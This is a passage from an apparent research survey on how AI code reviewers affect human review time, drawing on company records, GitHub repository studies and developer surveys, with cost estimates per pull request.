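### Asking for a human judgement first

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

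Like Ghanem's similar recommendation, this can't shorten the human's search, but it could make the result more thorough. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, people without AI help found about 50% of the planted issues and GPT-4 found 42%. If their misses were independent, together they would find about 71%, or nearly one more issue per program than developers found when they saw GPT-4's review first. GPT-4 raised about nine points per program, so reading them afterwards at 1.5 minutes each would add about 13 minutes to a review, or roughly 16 minutes for each extra issue caught. That would be worthwhile for a change to a payment system, where a missed bug could take hours to fix, but not for most of the minor problems GPT-4 reported.

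## Company records of human review time

Company records cover months of ordinary work by hundreds or thousands of engineers, while experiments time people on a few small tasks. But most of these records are timestamps of when a pull request was opened, first commented on and merged. They show how long a change took to get through review, which can be very different from how long anyone spent reading it.

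Suppose the login change waits 18 hours for a reviewer, who reads it for ten minutes and asks for a fix. The author makes the fix 16 hours later, and the reviewer reads it again for five minutes and approves it. The waiting time is 18 hours, and the active review time, which many companies measure from first review to approval, is about 16 hours. The reviewer has worked for 15 minutes. An AI reviewer that commented immediately might cut the elapsed time by most of a day without saving any of those 15 minutes, while one that halved the reading time would hardly change the elapsed time. Only total human hours correspond to the checking time in the cost model, and companies seldom record them.

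### A firm that ordered its output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is a study of an unnamed, mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. The company set no spending limit on AI coding tools. Researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, along with logs of their AI use, from January 2024 to April 2026. No company employee took part in the analysis.

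Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If one developer's output rose 30% while colleagues' output rose 10%, the researchers attributed only the growth beyond 10% to AI. This accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, including the order itself, and for early adopters already being more productive. By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, compared with a doubling in the raw average.

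A similar comparison suggests that developers' pull requests took about 12% longer to get through review after the developers started using AI. The company-wide data on review show only a before and an after, with no comparison group. The last column of the table combines each change in share with the 3.1-fold growth in pull requests, so its figures are approximate.

| Pull requests with | Share before | Share after | Growth in number |
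|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |

People reviewed a smaller share of the changes but far more changes in total. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Total human hours would have fallen only if the average human review took less than about 42% as long as before. That is possible, but the study has no data on reading time.

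The AI reviewer does not appear to have reduced the work of human review, since people neither commented on more changes each nor finished those reviews sooner. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more changes skipped the slow review queue. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. It kept up with the higher output mainly by having people examine a smaller share of the changes.

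Reviewers may still have saved some time. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so three commented reviews a month may have covered more code than before. A reviewer may also read the code carefully and approve it without comment because the AI reviewer has already raised everything worth raising, but in the records this looks the same as an approval by someone who barely looked. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who were given GPT-4's review found few of the issues it had missed, so a person's silence after an AI review is weak evidence that nothing is left to find.

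After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from that review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Some of the difference may be because the labelled pull requests involved more complicated work.

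### What a flat revert rate can miss

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At this firm, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say this evidence can't rule out slower or less visible harms.

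Teams revert a change only if someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Adding a small fix is often easier, especially once other code depends on the change. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reverts, and engineers revert one escaped defect in ten. If one more pull request in a hundred lets a defect through, the share of reverts rises only from 2% to 2.1%. If each escaped defect takes ten hours of work, the extra defects would add an average of six minutes per pull request, which could cancel much of the time the company saved by skipping human review.

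The data on bug fixes are less reassuring than the data on reverts. By April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, after adjusting for differences between developers. Some of these fixes may be for older bugs. AI tools also write clearer titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.

The researchers checked whether authors had to fix their own AI-written code. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But the author also opened a new-feature pull request 4.8 points more often, so most of the difference seems to come from authors being busier. The check misses bugs that a colleague fixes, bugs that surface after the first week, and code that works but will be hard to change.

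The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. If a company merges 3.1 times as many changes and the same share fail, its engineers have 3.1 times as many failures to fix. At this firm, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times even though the share of changes reverted fell. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites similar 2025 figures from the analytics company Faros AI, in which teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks and had 9% more bugs. If both figures cover the same work, those teams had fewer bugs per task. Their review time was 91% longer.

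### Review at several hundred firms

A firm with unlimited AI budgets and an order to double its output may not be typical. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from several hundred firms on Jellyfish, a platform that tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, partly because some took much longer over security checks, legal approval and trials. They compared changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This isolates the effect of agents if both groups would have changed in similar ways without them.

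The estimates changed considerably between versions of the paper. The table compares the August 4, 2026 version with the November 14 version. The November figures come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
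| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks, so the November estimate suggests that more of the extra code is now reaching users, though the estimate is still much smaller than the growth in code. They also tested in August whether tasks had become larger and found no sign of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a wider gap, with coding activity rising by as much as 180% but software releases by only about 30%. They attribute it to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it.

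Chen and Stratton identify code review as a bottleneck. The August version reports that reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. According to Woodruff, the November version reports that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

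The closest figure to total human hours is the November version's estimate that review labour rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. If this estimate covers the same firms and period as the counts of code, review labour grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines, so people spent about as long reviewing each line as before, even though each approval took over 50% longer. The longer approval times would then come mostly from queues and delays between readings.

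Woodruff reports from the November version that 79.1% of these firms had adopted AI review tools, while people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The study doesn't show that the tools fail to save time, because it measures what happened after firms adopted coding agents, not AI reviewers. Review might have slowed even more without the tools.

Firms also may not use a tool much after adopting it. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, which covers a time when few Jellyfish customers had settled on a tool, reports that firms with review agents ran them on an average of only 22% of reviews. People responded to 56% of the agents' reviews, and only 18% led to a change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

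Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Reviewers at these firms wrote more comments per change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by contrast, moved towards approving changes without comment or with no human review. Woodruff suggests that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, which could explain the difference.

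More careful review limits output because few people can do it. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so hiring more engineers wouldn't quickly shorten the queue. In the November version's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff warns that this gives companies a strong incentive to shorten approval times by any means. A company could make changes easier for people to read or have a model approve them without anyone reading them, and its approval times would look the same either way.

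### Shorter waits at Atlassian, longer ones at Beko

The software company Atlassian has published some of the most favourable figures on an AI reviewer. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) describes the tool, which ran on more than 2,000 of the company's code repositories in the year to June 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the comments. A second model removed those that did not fit the code, and a third, trained on how engineers had responded to earlier comments, removed those they were unlikely to act on. In a week in July 2025, 38.7% of the AI comments and 44.45% of human comments led engineers to change the relevant lines in their next commit.

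Pull requests with AI comments took a median of 14.35 hours from opening to merging, 30.8% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. The 43,633 pull requests with comments and the 42,981 without came from the same repositories, so the comparison is not between teams that had the tool and teams that lacked it. Whatever led the tool to comment on some changes and not others, such as their size or type, could also have affected how quickly they merged.

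A second analysis avoids that problem by following the weekly median for a year before the tool's wide release and 24 weeks after it. Cycle time and the number of human comments both fell significantly after the release. But the analysis has no comparison group, so other changes at Atlassian in the same months could account for some or all of the declines.

The 6.4-hour difference in median time includes waiting, so it doesn't mean anyone worked 6.4 hours less. The study's nearest measure of human effort is the number of human comments, which averaged 2.87 on pull requests where the tool had commented and 4.45 on the others. Writing 1.6 fewer comments saves some time, but a reviewer still has to read the code. The tool also averaged 2.1 comments of its own per pull request. At the July rate, about 1.3 of those would lead to no change, and dismissing them would take about two minutes at the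 cost model's 1.5 minutes each. The tool could therefore save human time even if it shortened each review only slightly, but the study doesn't measure whether it did.

Atlassian says in a company post that engineers used to wait an average of 18 hours for a first review comment, about a quarter of total cycle time, and that its AI reviewer cut this wait to zero. The wait is zero because software now writes the first comment. The code's author can start on fixes straight away, but may wait just as long for a human reviewer. The post also reports that cycle time fell 45% at Atlassian and 32% for customers in a trial, from 4.18 to 2.85 days. These figures also combine waiting and review time.

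An older study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), found that merging became slower after the appliance maker Beko introduced an AI reviewer. It covers 4,335 pull requests in three projects, 1,568 of them from after the change. The table shows the average time to close a pull request and the average number of human comments on it.

| Project | Time before | Time after | Human comments before | Human comments after |
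|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2h 48m | 4h 38m | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6h 6m | 3h 7m | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20h 22m | 30h 51m | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All | 5h 52m | 8h 20m | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, about twelve times as many as people had left. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, so they seem to have found most of them worth acting on. The researchers suggest that handling the extra comments slowed the work. In the one project that sped up, human comments fell by nearly four-fifths, so that team may have left more of the checking to the AI.

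The Beko study has no comparison group and its tool dates from 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about how good today's AI reviewers are. But a better model could still slow merging, because acting on useful comments takes time too. The delay may be worthwhile if the fixes prevent later trouble. The study measured elapsed time and comments, but not human hours or the defects that review missed.

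### Merging without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that Meta's RADAR system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. If a person would have spent five minutes reviewing each merged change, the saving would be about 27,600 hours. The five minutes is an illustrative assumption, because the paper measures elapsed time, not reading time. The estimate also overstates the saving for some changes written by people, because RADAR only postpones their human review until after the merge.

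The AI reviewer is one of several filters in RADAR. The system first excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A separate statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. For many automated changes the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% if the instructions that produced them have a good record. A set of agent instructions becomes ineligible if any change it produced has caused an incident in the past 60 days. The AI reviewer, a language model, then reads each remaining change and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk. Some edits that follow a fixed rule skip this reading because engineers have already vetted the rule.

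RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Much of that difference may come from selection. The paper gives an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then cause incidents at about one-thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes, before any review by a language model.

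A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and count the later failures in both halves. Meta does have some more direct evidence from experts who examined the incidents from RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This supports replacing human review for the changes RADAR selects, but not for the riskier ones it sends to people.

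The median time changes spent waiting for review and in review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publication to close. No time can fall by more than 100%, so this probably means human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Easy changes may also have gone through human review faster than average.

The benefit to the rest of the company depends on what reviewers do with the time they save. Over the previous year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, the average human-written change had roughly doubled in size, and people were reviewing a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. If reviewers use the time to work through that backlog or to read risky changes more carefully, RADAR could improve checking without reducing the hours Meta spends on it.

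### Findings and prices at the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on what their reviewers find and how engineers respond, but these are only indirect evidence of how many hours people spend on review. After Anthropic introduced Code Review internally, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and the company says many changes had been getting only a quick look. The tool therefore gave Anthropic more checking, rather than the same checking in less human time.

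Code Review's effect on human work varies with the size of the change. On pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, it reported something 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 issues. At 1.5 minutes per issue, reading and judging those would take about 11 minutes, plus time for any repairs. On pull requests of fewer than 50 lines, it reported something 31% of the time, with an average of half an issue.

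Code Review costs $15–25 per review. At $20, that equals 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so a review pays for itself if it shortens human review by 12 minutes more than its findings take to handle. If an escaped defect takes up ten hours of engineer time, or $1,000, the tool could instead break even by preventing one extra defect in every 50 pull requests, before counting the time spent on its findings. The second condition looks easier to meet, but the benefit would appear as fewer later failures rather than fewer review hours.

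The cost of AI review grows with output. The firm that doubled its output reached about 44 pull requests per developer per month. Reviewing all of them at $20 each would cost nearly $900 per developer, or about nine hours of engineering time. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent roughly 26 to 43 hours a month on review. A developer with that workload would have to save between a fifth and a third of that time for shorter reviews alone to cover the price. A cheaper AI reviewer or a less thorough review of small changes would lower that threshold.

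OpenAI uses its own AI reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. It adds that OpenAI designed the reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it missed more defects, so that developers would keep trusting it.

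These response rates are hard to compare between companies. Atlassian's 38.7% is the share of comments followed by a change to the same lines, Beko's 73.8% is based on developers' own labels, and Jellyfish's 18% is a share of whole reviews instead of comments. Reactions are also an incomplete measure, since Atlassian found that engineers rarely clicked the buttons for rating a comment.

OpenAI also says that engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests. That figure covers both writing and reviewing code, and keen users may have been more productive before they adopted Codex, as early adopters were at the firm that doubled its output.

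According to Trębacz, the same Codex model writes and reviews code at OpenAI. Response rates can't measure how many of its own mistakes the model misses, because developers can't react to a comment it never wrote.

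## How developers respond to AI reviews in public repositories

Public repositories on GitHub keep every comment, reply, later edit and merge time, so researchers can see what happened to each AI comment, which company records seldom show. Researchers call this method repository mining and can use it to follow hundreds of thousands of AI comments through real projects.

If the AI comment about the expired login session gets no reply, the engineer may have made the proposed fix, fixed the fault another way, put it off or never read the comment. Mining repository data can usually identify the first case but often can't distinguish between the other three. It also can't measure how many minutes people spend reading, or detect when a human reviewer skips part of the search for faults because the AI reviewer has covered it.

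Counting review comments also leaves out defects that nobody found. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in commits that reviewers approved.

### Suggestions that developers adopt

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Each conversation is about one block of changed code. Many include a suggestion, replacement code that the pull request's author can commit directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change was still there when the pull request merged. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

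| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adoption rate | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Not adopted | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

Developers adopted almost the same number of suggestions from AI and human reviewers, but the AI reviewers gave them far more to read. At 1.5 minutes per suggestion, developers would spend about nine minutes reading for each AI suggestion they adopted and less than three for each human one. However, a person also has to find and write each human suggestion. If that takes more than about 3.6 minutes, the AI suggestions take less human time per adoption. This assumes that developers read every suggestion and that adopted AI and human suggestions are equally valuable. Neither is certain, especially as 85–87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply.

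The human rate may be high partly because human reviewers write out a fix only when it is simple. They included replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers. The gap is smaller on a broader measure that also counts comments without replacement code. Almost half of human comments on human-written code led to a related change, and about a quarter of AI comments did so without further discussion.

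AI reviewers also made 33,019 suggestions that the researchers' classifier labelled as fixes for defects, while people made 616. At the published adoption rates, developers adopted about 5,500 of the AI fixes and 330 of the human ones. AI reviewers therefore contributed many fixes despite their low adoption rate, although people may have found many other defects and left the code's authors to fix them.

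Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly longer and more complex. A hundred of them would add about 24 lines of code, compared with nine for a hundred human suggestions. The AI suggestions would also add about four paths through the program, while the human suggestions would remove about six. Some of this extra code may be useful, since a check for missing data adds both a line and a path. The study didn't measure whether the additions made the code harder to maintain or less likely to fail.

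Review conversations had 11.8% more comments when people reviewed agent-written code than when they reviewed human-written code (about 1.97 versus 1.76). The count includes the agents' own replies, so human effort may have risen by less than 11.8%. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

### Comments on lines and comments on files

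Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, found that developers addressed 60% of human review comments but only 0.9–19.2% of AI comments. They compared comments from four AI tools that run through GitHub's automation service with human comments from the same projects and period. They used one language model to classify whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to check whether later edits had acted on at least one suggestion in it. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) cite the figures in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*.

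| Reviewer | What a comment covers | Comments | No specific suggestion | Addressed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | Specific lines | 1,166 | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | A block of changed lines | 713 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | A block of changed lines | 169 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | A whole file | 2,831 | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | A whole file | 773 | 19.7% | 0.9% |

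A comment on a whole file is harder to act on because the developer has to work out which lines it refers to. A tool that comments on whole files may also comment on every changed file, whether or not it has found a problem. Nobody changed the file again before the merge after 87% of the whole-file comments, compared with 52% of AI comments on blocks of lines and 8% of human comments.

A whole-file comment may contain several suggestions, and it counts as addressed if the developer acts on even one. The low rates for whole-file tools could therefore overstate how many of their suggestions developers used.

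But granularity can't explain the whole difference, because ai-codereviewer also commented on blocks of lines and did little better than ChatGPT-CodeReview. The prompt for CodeRabbit's tool had more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while the prompt for ChatGPT-CodeReview was just a request for a brief review. Including code also seems to help. Among AI comments with a specific suggestion, developers addressed 23% of those that were more than half code and 4% of those with no code.

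These tools used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current AI reviewers. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 16.6% in the conversation study, which counted only cases where the new code resembled the suggestion.

### Why developers ignore a comment

An ignored comment may be a false alarm, a correct point too minor to act on, or a warning about a real defect that the developer lets through. The response rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

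*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used developers' replies to separate some of these cases. The researchers collected 332,693 comments by CodeRabbit from 239 repositories, up to September 2025. Only 31,073, or 9%, had a reply. A language model sorted the replies after the researchers had sorted a sample by hand. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

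| Developer's response | Share of comments with a reply |
|---|---:|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Asked a colleague about it | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it as redundant or outside the scope of the change | 8.3% |
| Rejected it as a deliberate trade-off or a matter of preference | 23.6% |

CodeRabbit's precision on these comments was 36% if only accepted comments count as correct, and 76% if all comments count as correct except those that developers called false alarms. Benchmarks with incomplete answer keys have a similar problem, because a valid comment can count against the reviewer. The comments without replies could be better or worse, since some developers fix a problem without saying so and others dismiss a bad comment without explaining.

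Deliberate trade-offs are the hardest to judge. In one case, CodeRabbit flagged a function for not handling errors, and the developer replied that this was intentional in a prototype. The missing error handling matters little if the team discards the prototype, but it is a defect if the code goes into service unchanged. Over the two years, the share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among rejected comments, deliberate trade-offs became more common.

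In their conversation study, Zhong and colleagues examined why developers didn't adopt 383 AI suggestions. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently. If that last share held for all unadopted suggestions, about 37% of AI suggestions would have led to a fix, compared with the 16.6% that developers adopted. That estimate may be too high, because the sample came from conversations in which someone had responded. In a further 11.2% of cases, the developer claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching change. Some of those may be defects that were never fixed.

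Developers can also be wrong to reject a comment. Sun and colleagues describe an experienced developer who twice refused to add a test checking that a data-reduction function kept the start and end of the time range. The developer correctly objected that the proposed test would fail because of rounding. The AI reviewer then suggested a version that allowed for rounding, which the developer adopted. A researcher who looked only at the first reply would have counted the comment as a false alarm.

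Matching ignored AI review comments with later bug fixes would show how many pointed to real defects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a verified fix within 30 days for 4.5% of merged agent pull requests, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. The information available at merge differed little between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. The study doesn't report how many of these defects an AI reviewer had flagged before the merge.

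### Faster decisions and review quality

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. The researchers divided each project's history into three periods. The first ended when a language model began to comment on changes, and the second ended when an AI agent that could also look up other files and run tools began to review them. They measured speed as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.

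| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per thousand lines before AI | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Early, with heavy use of language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

In the first and third groups, but not among the early adopters, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were also faster than human-only reviews from the same period. These are associations, and other changes in the projects may explain some of the improvement.

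Dividing by lines of code can also make reviews look faster than they are. A 200-line change that waits two days scores ten days per thousand lines. If an agent writes 400 lines for the same task and the change still waits two days, the score drops to five.

For quality, Zhong and colleagues counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process. A pull request has a smell if any of these is true:

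- The decision takes more than two days.
- One reviewer handles at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change exceeds 500 lines.
- It goes through more than three rounds of requested changes.
- The description lacks context.
- Nobody except the author, human or AI, reviews it.

Smells were more common in most kinds of review that involved AI than in human-only reviews, mainly because of the rule about relying on one reviewer. About 16% of human-only reviews broke that rule, compared with 53% of those involving agents. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on every pull request will break it even if several people also read each change. The last rule can miss a lack of human review, because a comment from an AI reviewer satisfies it even when no person has read the code. None of the six smells measures how many defects escaped, so the study can't show whether faster decisions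 let more bugs through.

In 75–95% of agent-led reviews, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. That person may have relied on the summary to avoid a long inspection that was unnecessary, or to skip one that was needed.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 7,416 comments by automated reviewers on 4,532 agent pull requests. Pull requests with more comments took longer to resolve, and their comments were on average less relevant and less clear. Large or difficult changes may explain part of the longer resolution times, since they tend to attract more comments and take longer anyway.

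### Pull requests with only AI comments

Chowdhury and colleagues compared agent pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers with those that had comments only from people. They left out pull requests that someone had formally approved or asked the author to change.

| Comments from | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
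| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

They argue that noisy comments contributed to the lower merge rate. To measure noise, they calculated a signal ratio for each of the 98 pull requests in the first group that closed without merging. The signal ratio is the share of comments that raise an important issue, such as a crash, a security flaw or a performance problem. It was 30% or less for 59 of the 98.

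The ratio depends on a list of keywords, although two researchers also checked the matches. A comment can describe a serious bug, such as a shop applying a discount twice, without containing any of the keywords. The researchers didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 pull requests that were merged. Those may have had just as many noisy comments, in which case noise would not explain why the others failed. 36 of the 98 had comments from GitHub's security scanner, a different kind of tool from a general AI reviewer.

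The difference in merge rates could also come from which changes people choose to review. A maintainer who doesn't want a feature may never comment on it, so a pull request that was unlikely to merge anyway ends up with only automated comments. A low merge rate can be a good sign if the reviewers stopped bad code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, though a maintainer may have read some of those changes and merged them without writing anything. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in the recorded review of about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with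 2% on human work. Counting every human comment as a check on the code would therefore overstate how much checking people did.

### When a product reviews its own code

Shared errors should matter most when the same model writes and reviews a change. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that Copilot's reviewer wrote 91% of the automated reviews on Copilot's own pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 208,145 agent pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different product, including 4,773 reviewed by both.

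Three of the four products compared wrote more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on others, while OpenAI's Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. The higher counts don't rule out leniency towards a product's own work, because the changes may have differed in size and difficulty. A reviewer can also write many comments on a change and still miss a mistake that both it and the author tend to make.

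Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say their data can't show whether authors and reviewers share errors, because it doesn't identify the models or the real defects. Two products may run the same model, and one product may run several, so a review by a different product isn't always a cross-family review.

The study by Zhong and colleagues includes 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the author and reviewer were the same agent. About 31% of the 928 led to a related change without further discussion, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed human-written code. The higher rate could mean that the comments were better or that agents accept suggestions more readily than people do.

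An experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. Copilot reviewed five pull requests that had no defects, and coding agents running Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models then responded to its comments. With each model, the agent made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. On 24 defective pull requests, Copilot's review didn't significantly raise the share of defects that the agents repaired. When an agent wrote the pull request, an adopted comment is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found a real fault.

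Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related model or an independent one. A better test would use the agents' own mistakes. Researchers could take agent pull requests that later needed a bug fix, check whether the original AI reviewer had pointed out the bug, and compare same-model with different-model reviews. This would require projects to record which models wrote and reviewed each change, which public repositories rarely do.

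## What developers say about AI review in surveys and interviews

Repository data can't show whether a reviewer felt rushed, or why they read one change closely and skimmed another. Researchers can ask about this in surveys and interviews, although people may misjudge their own speed. The fullest evidence comes from Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590. They don't name the developers' company, but it is almost certainly Microsoft, because they worked there and mention "our company's" ethics review.

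### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. The survey went to a random sample, about 9% of whom gave usable answers. Of these, 82% had used AI for their own reviewing, and four-fifths of those users did so at least half the time. Asked about speed, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said it had made them slower. Asked about quality, 78% said AI had improved it and 4% said AI had made it worse.

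Newman and colleagues asked whether keeping up with reviews had been difficult over the past six weeks, and 62% agreed while 18% disagreed. They compared the answers with whether and how often people used AI for review, and whether and how often they saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed. None of the four measures was associated with less difficulty, as we would expect them to be if AI saved reviewers a lot of time. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (p = .006, a small effect size of 0.16).

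Newman and colleagues favour the explanation that overloaded reviewers are the most likely to adopt the tool. A software architect told the interviewers that he wrote a review agent after realising that reviews alone could fill eight hours a day.

Extra work may also use up the time saved, as happens in the cost model when agents produce more drafts. In the survey, 56% of respondents said keeping up had become harder since authors began using AI to write code, and 60% said they saw oversized changes more often.

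AI assistance may not make reviews much faster. A summary can make a change feel familiar without shortening the search for faults, and the developers Tufano and colleagues timed were not significantly faster with GPT-4's review.

A survey taken at a single time can't show which of these explanations is right, because it doesn't establish whether the heavy load or the tool came first. The questions about speed and about keeping up were also in separate questionnaires, and each person answered only one, so nobody can check whether the people who felt faster were the ones who kept up. The non-users weren't working without AI, since 93% of all respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they reviewed.

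The survey is evidence against the idea that adopting AI review is enough to end the overload. If the tool has a large benefit, something else must be cancelling it out. Comparing reviewers with similar workloads would help isolate the tool's effect, but a trial that gave the tool to a random half of teams and timed the reading in both halves would be much more convincing.

### What still takes time

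The respondents who answered questions about AI review tools also said how often they ran into particular problems.

| Problem | Met it at least half the time |
|---|---:|
| AI comments missed an important issue | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Worried about not having read closely enough after relying on AI | 46% |
| A comment was too trivial to be worth leaving | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
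| A comment was inaccurate or incomplete | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These figures measure how often a problem occurs, not how much time it takes up. Respondents could count only the missed issues that someone eventually noticed, so the 54% is not a miss rate.

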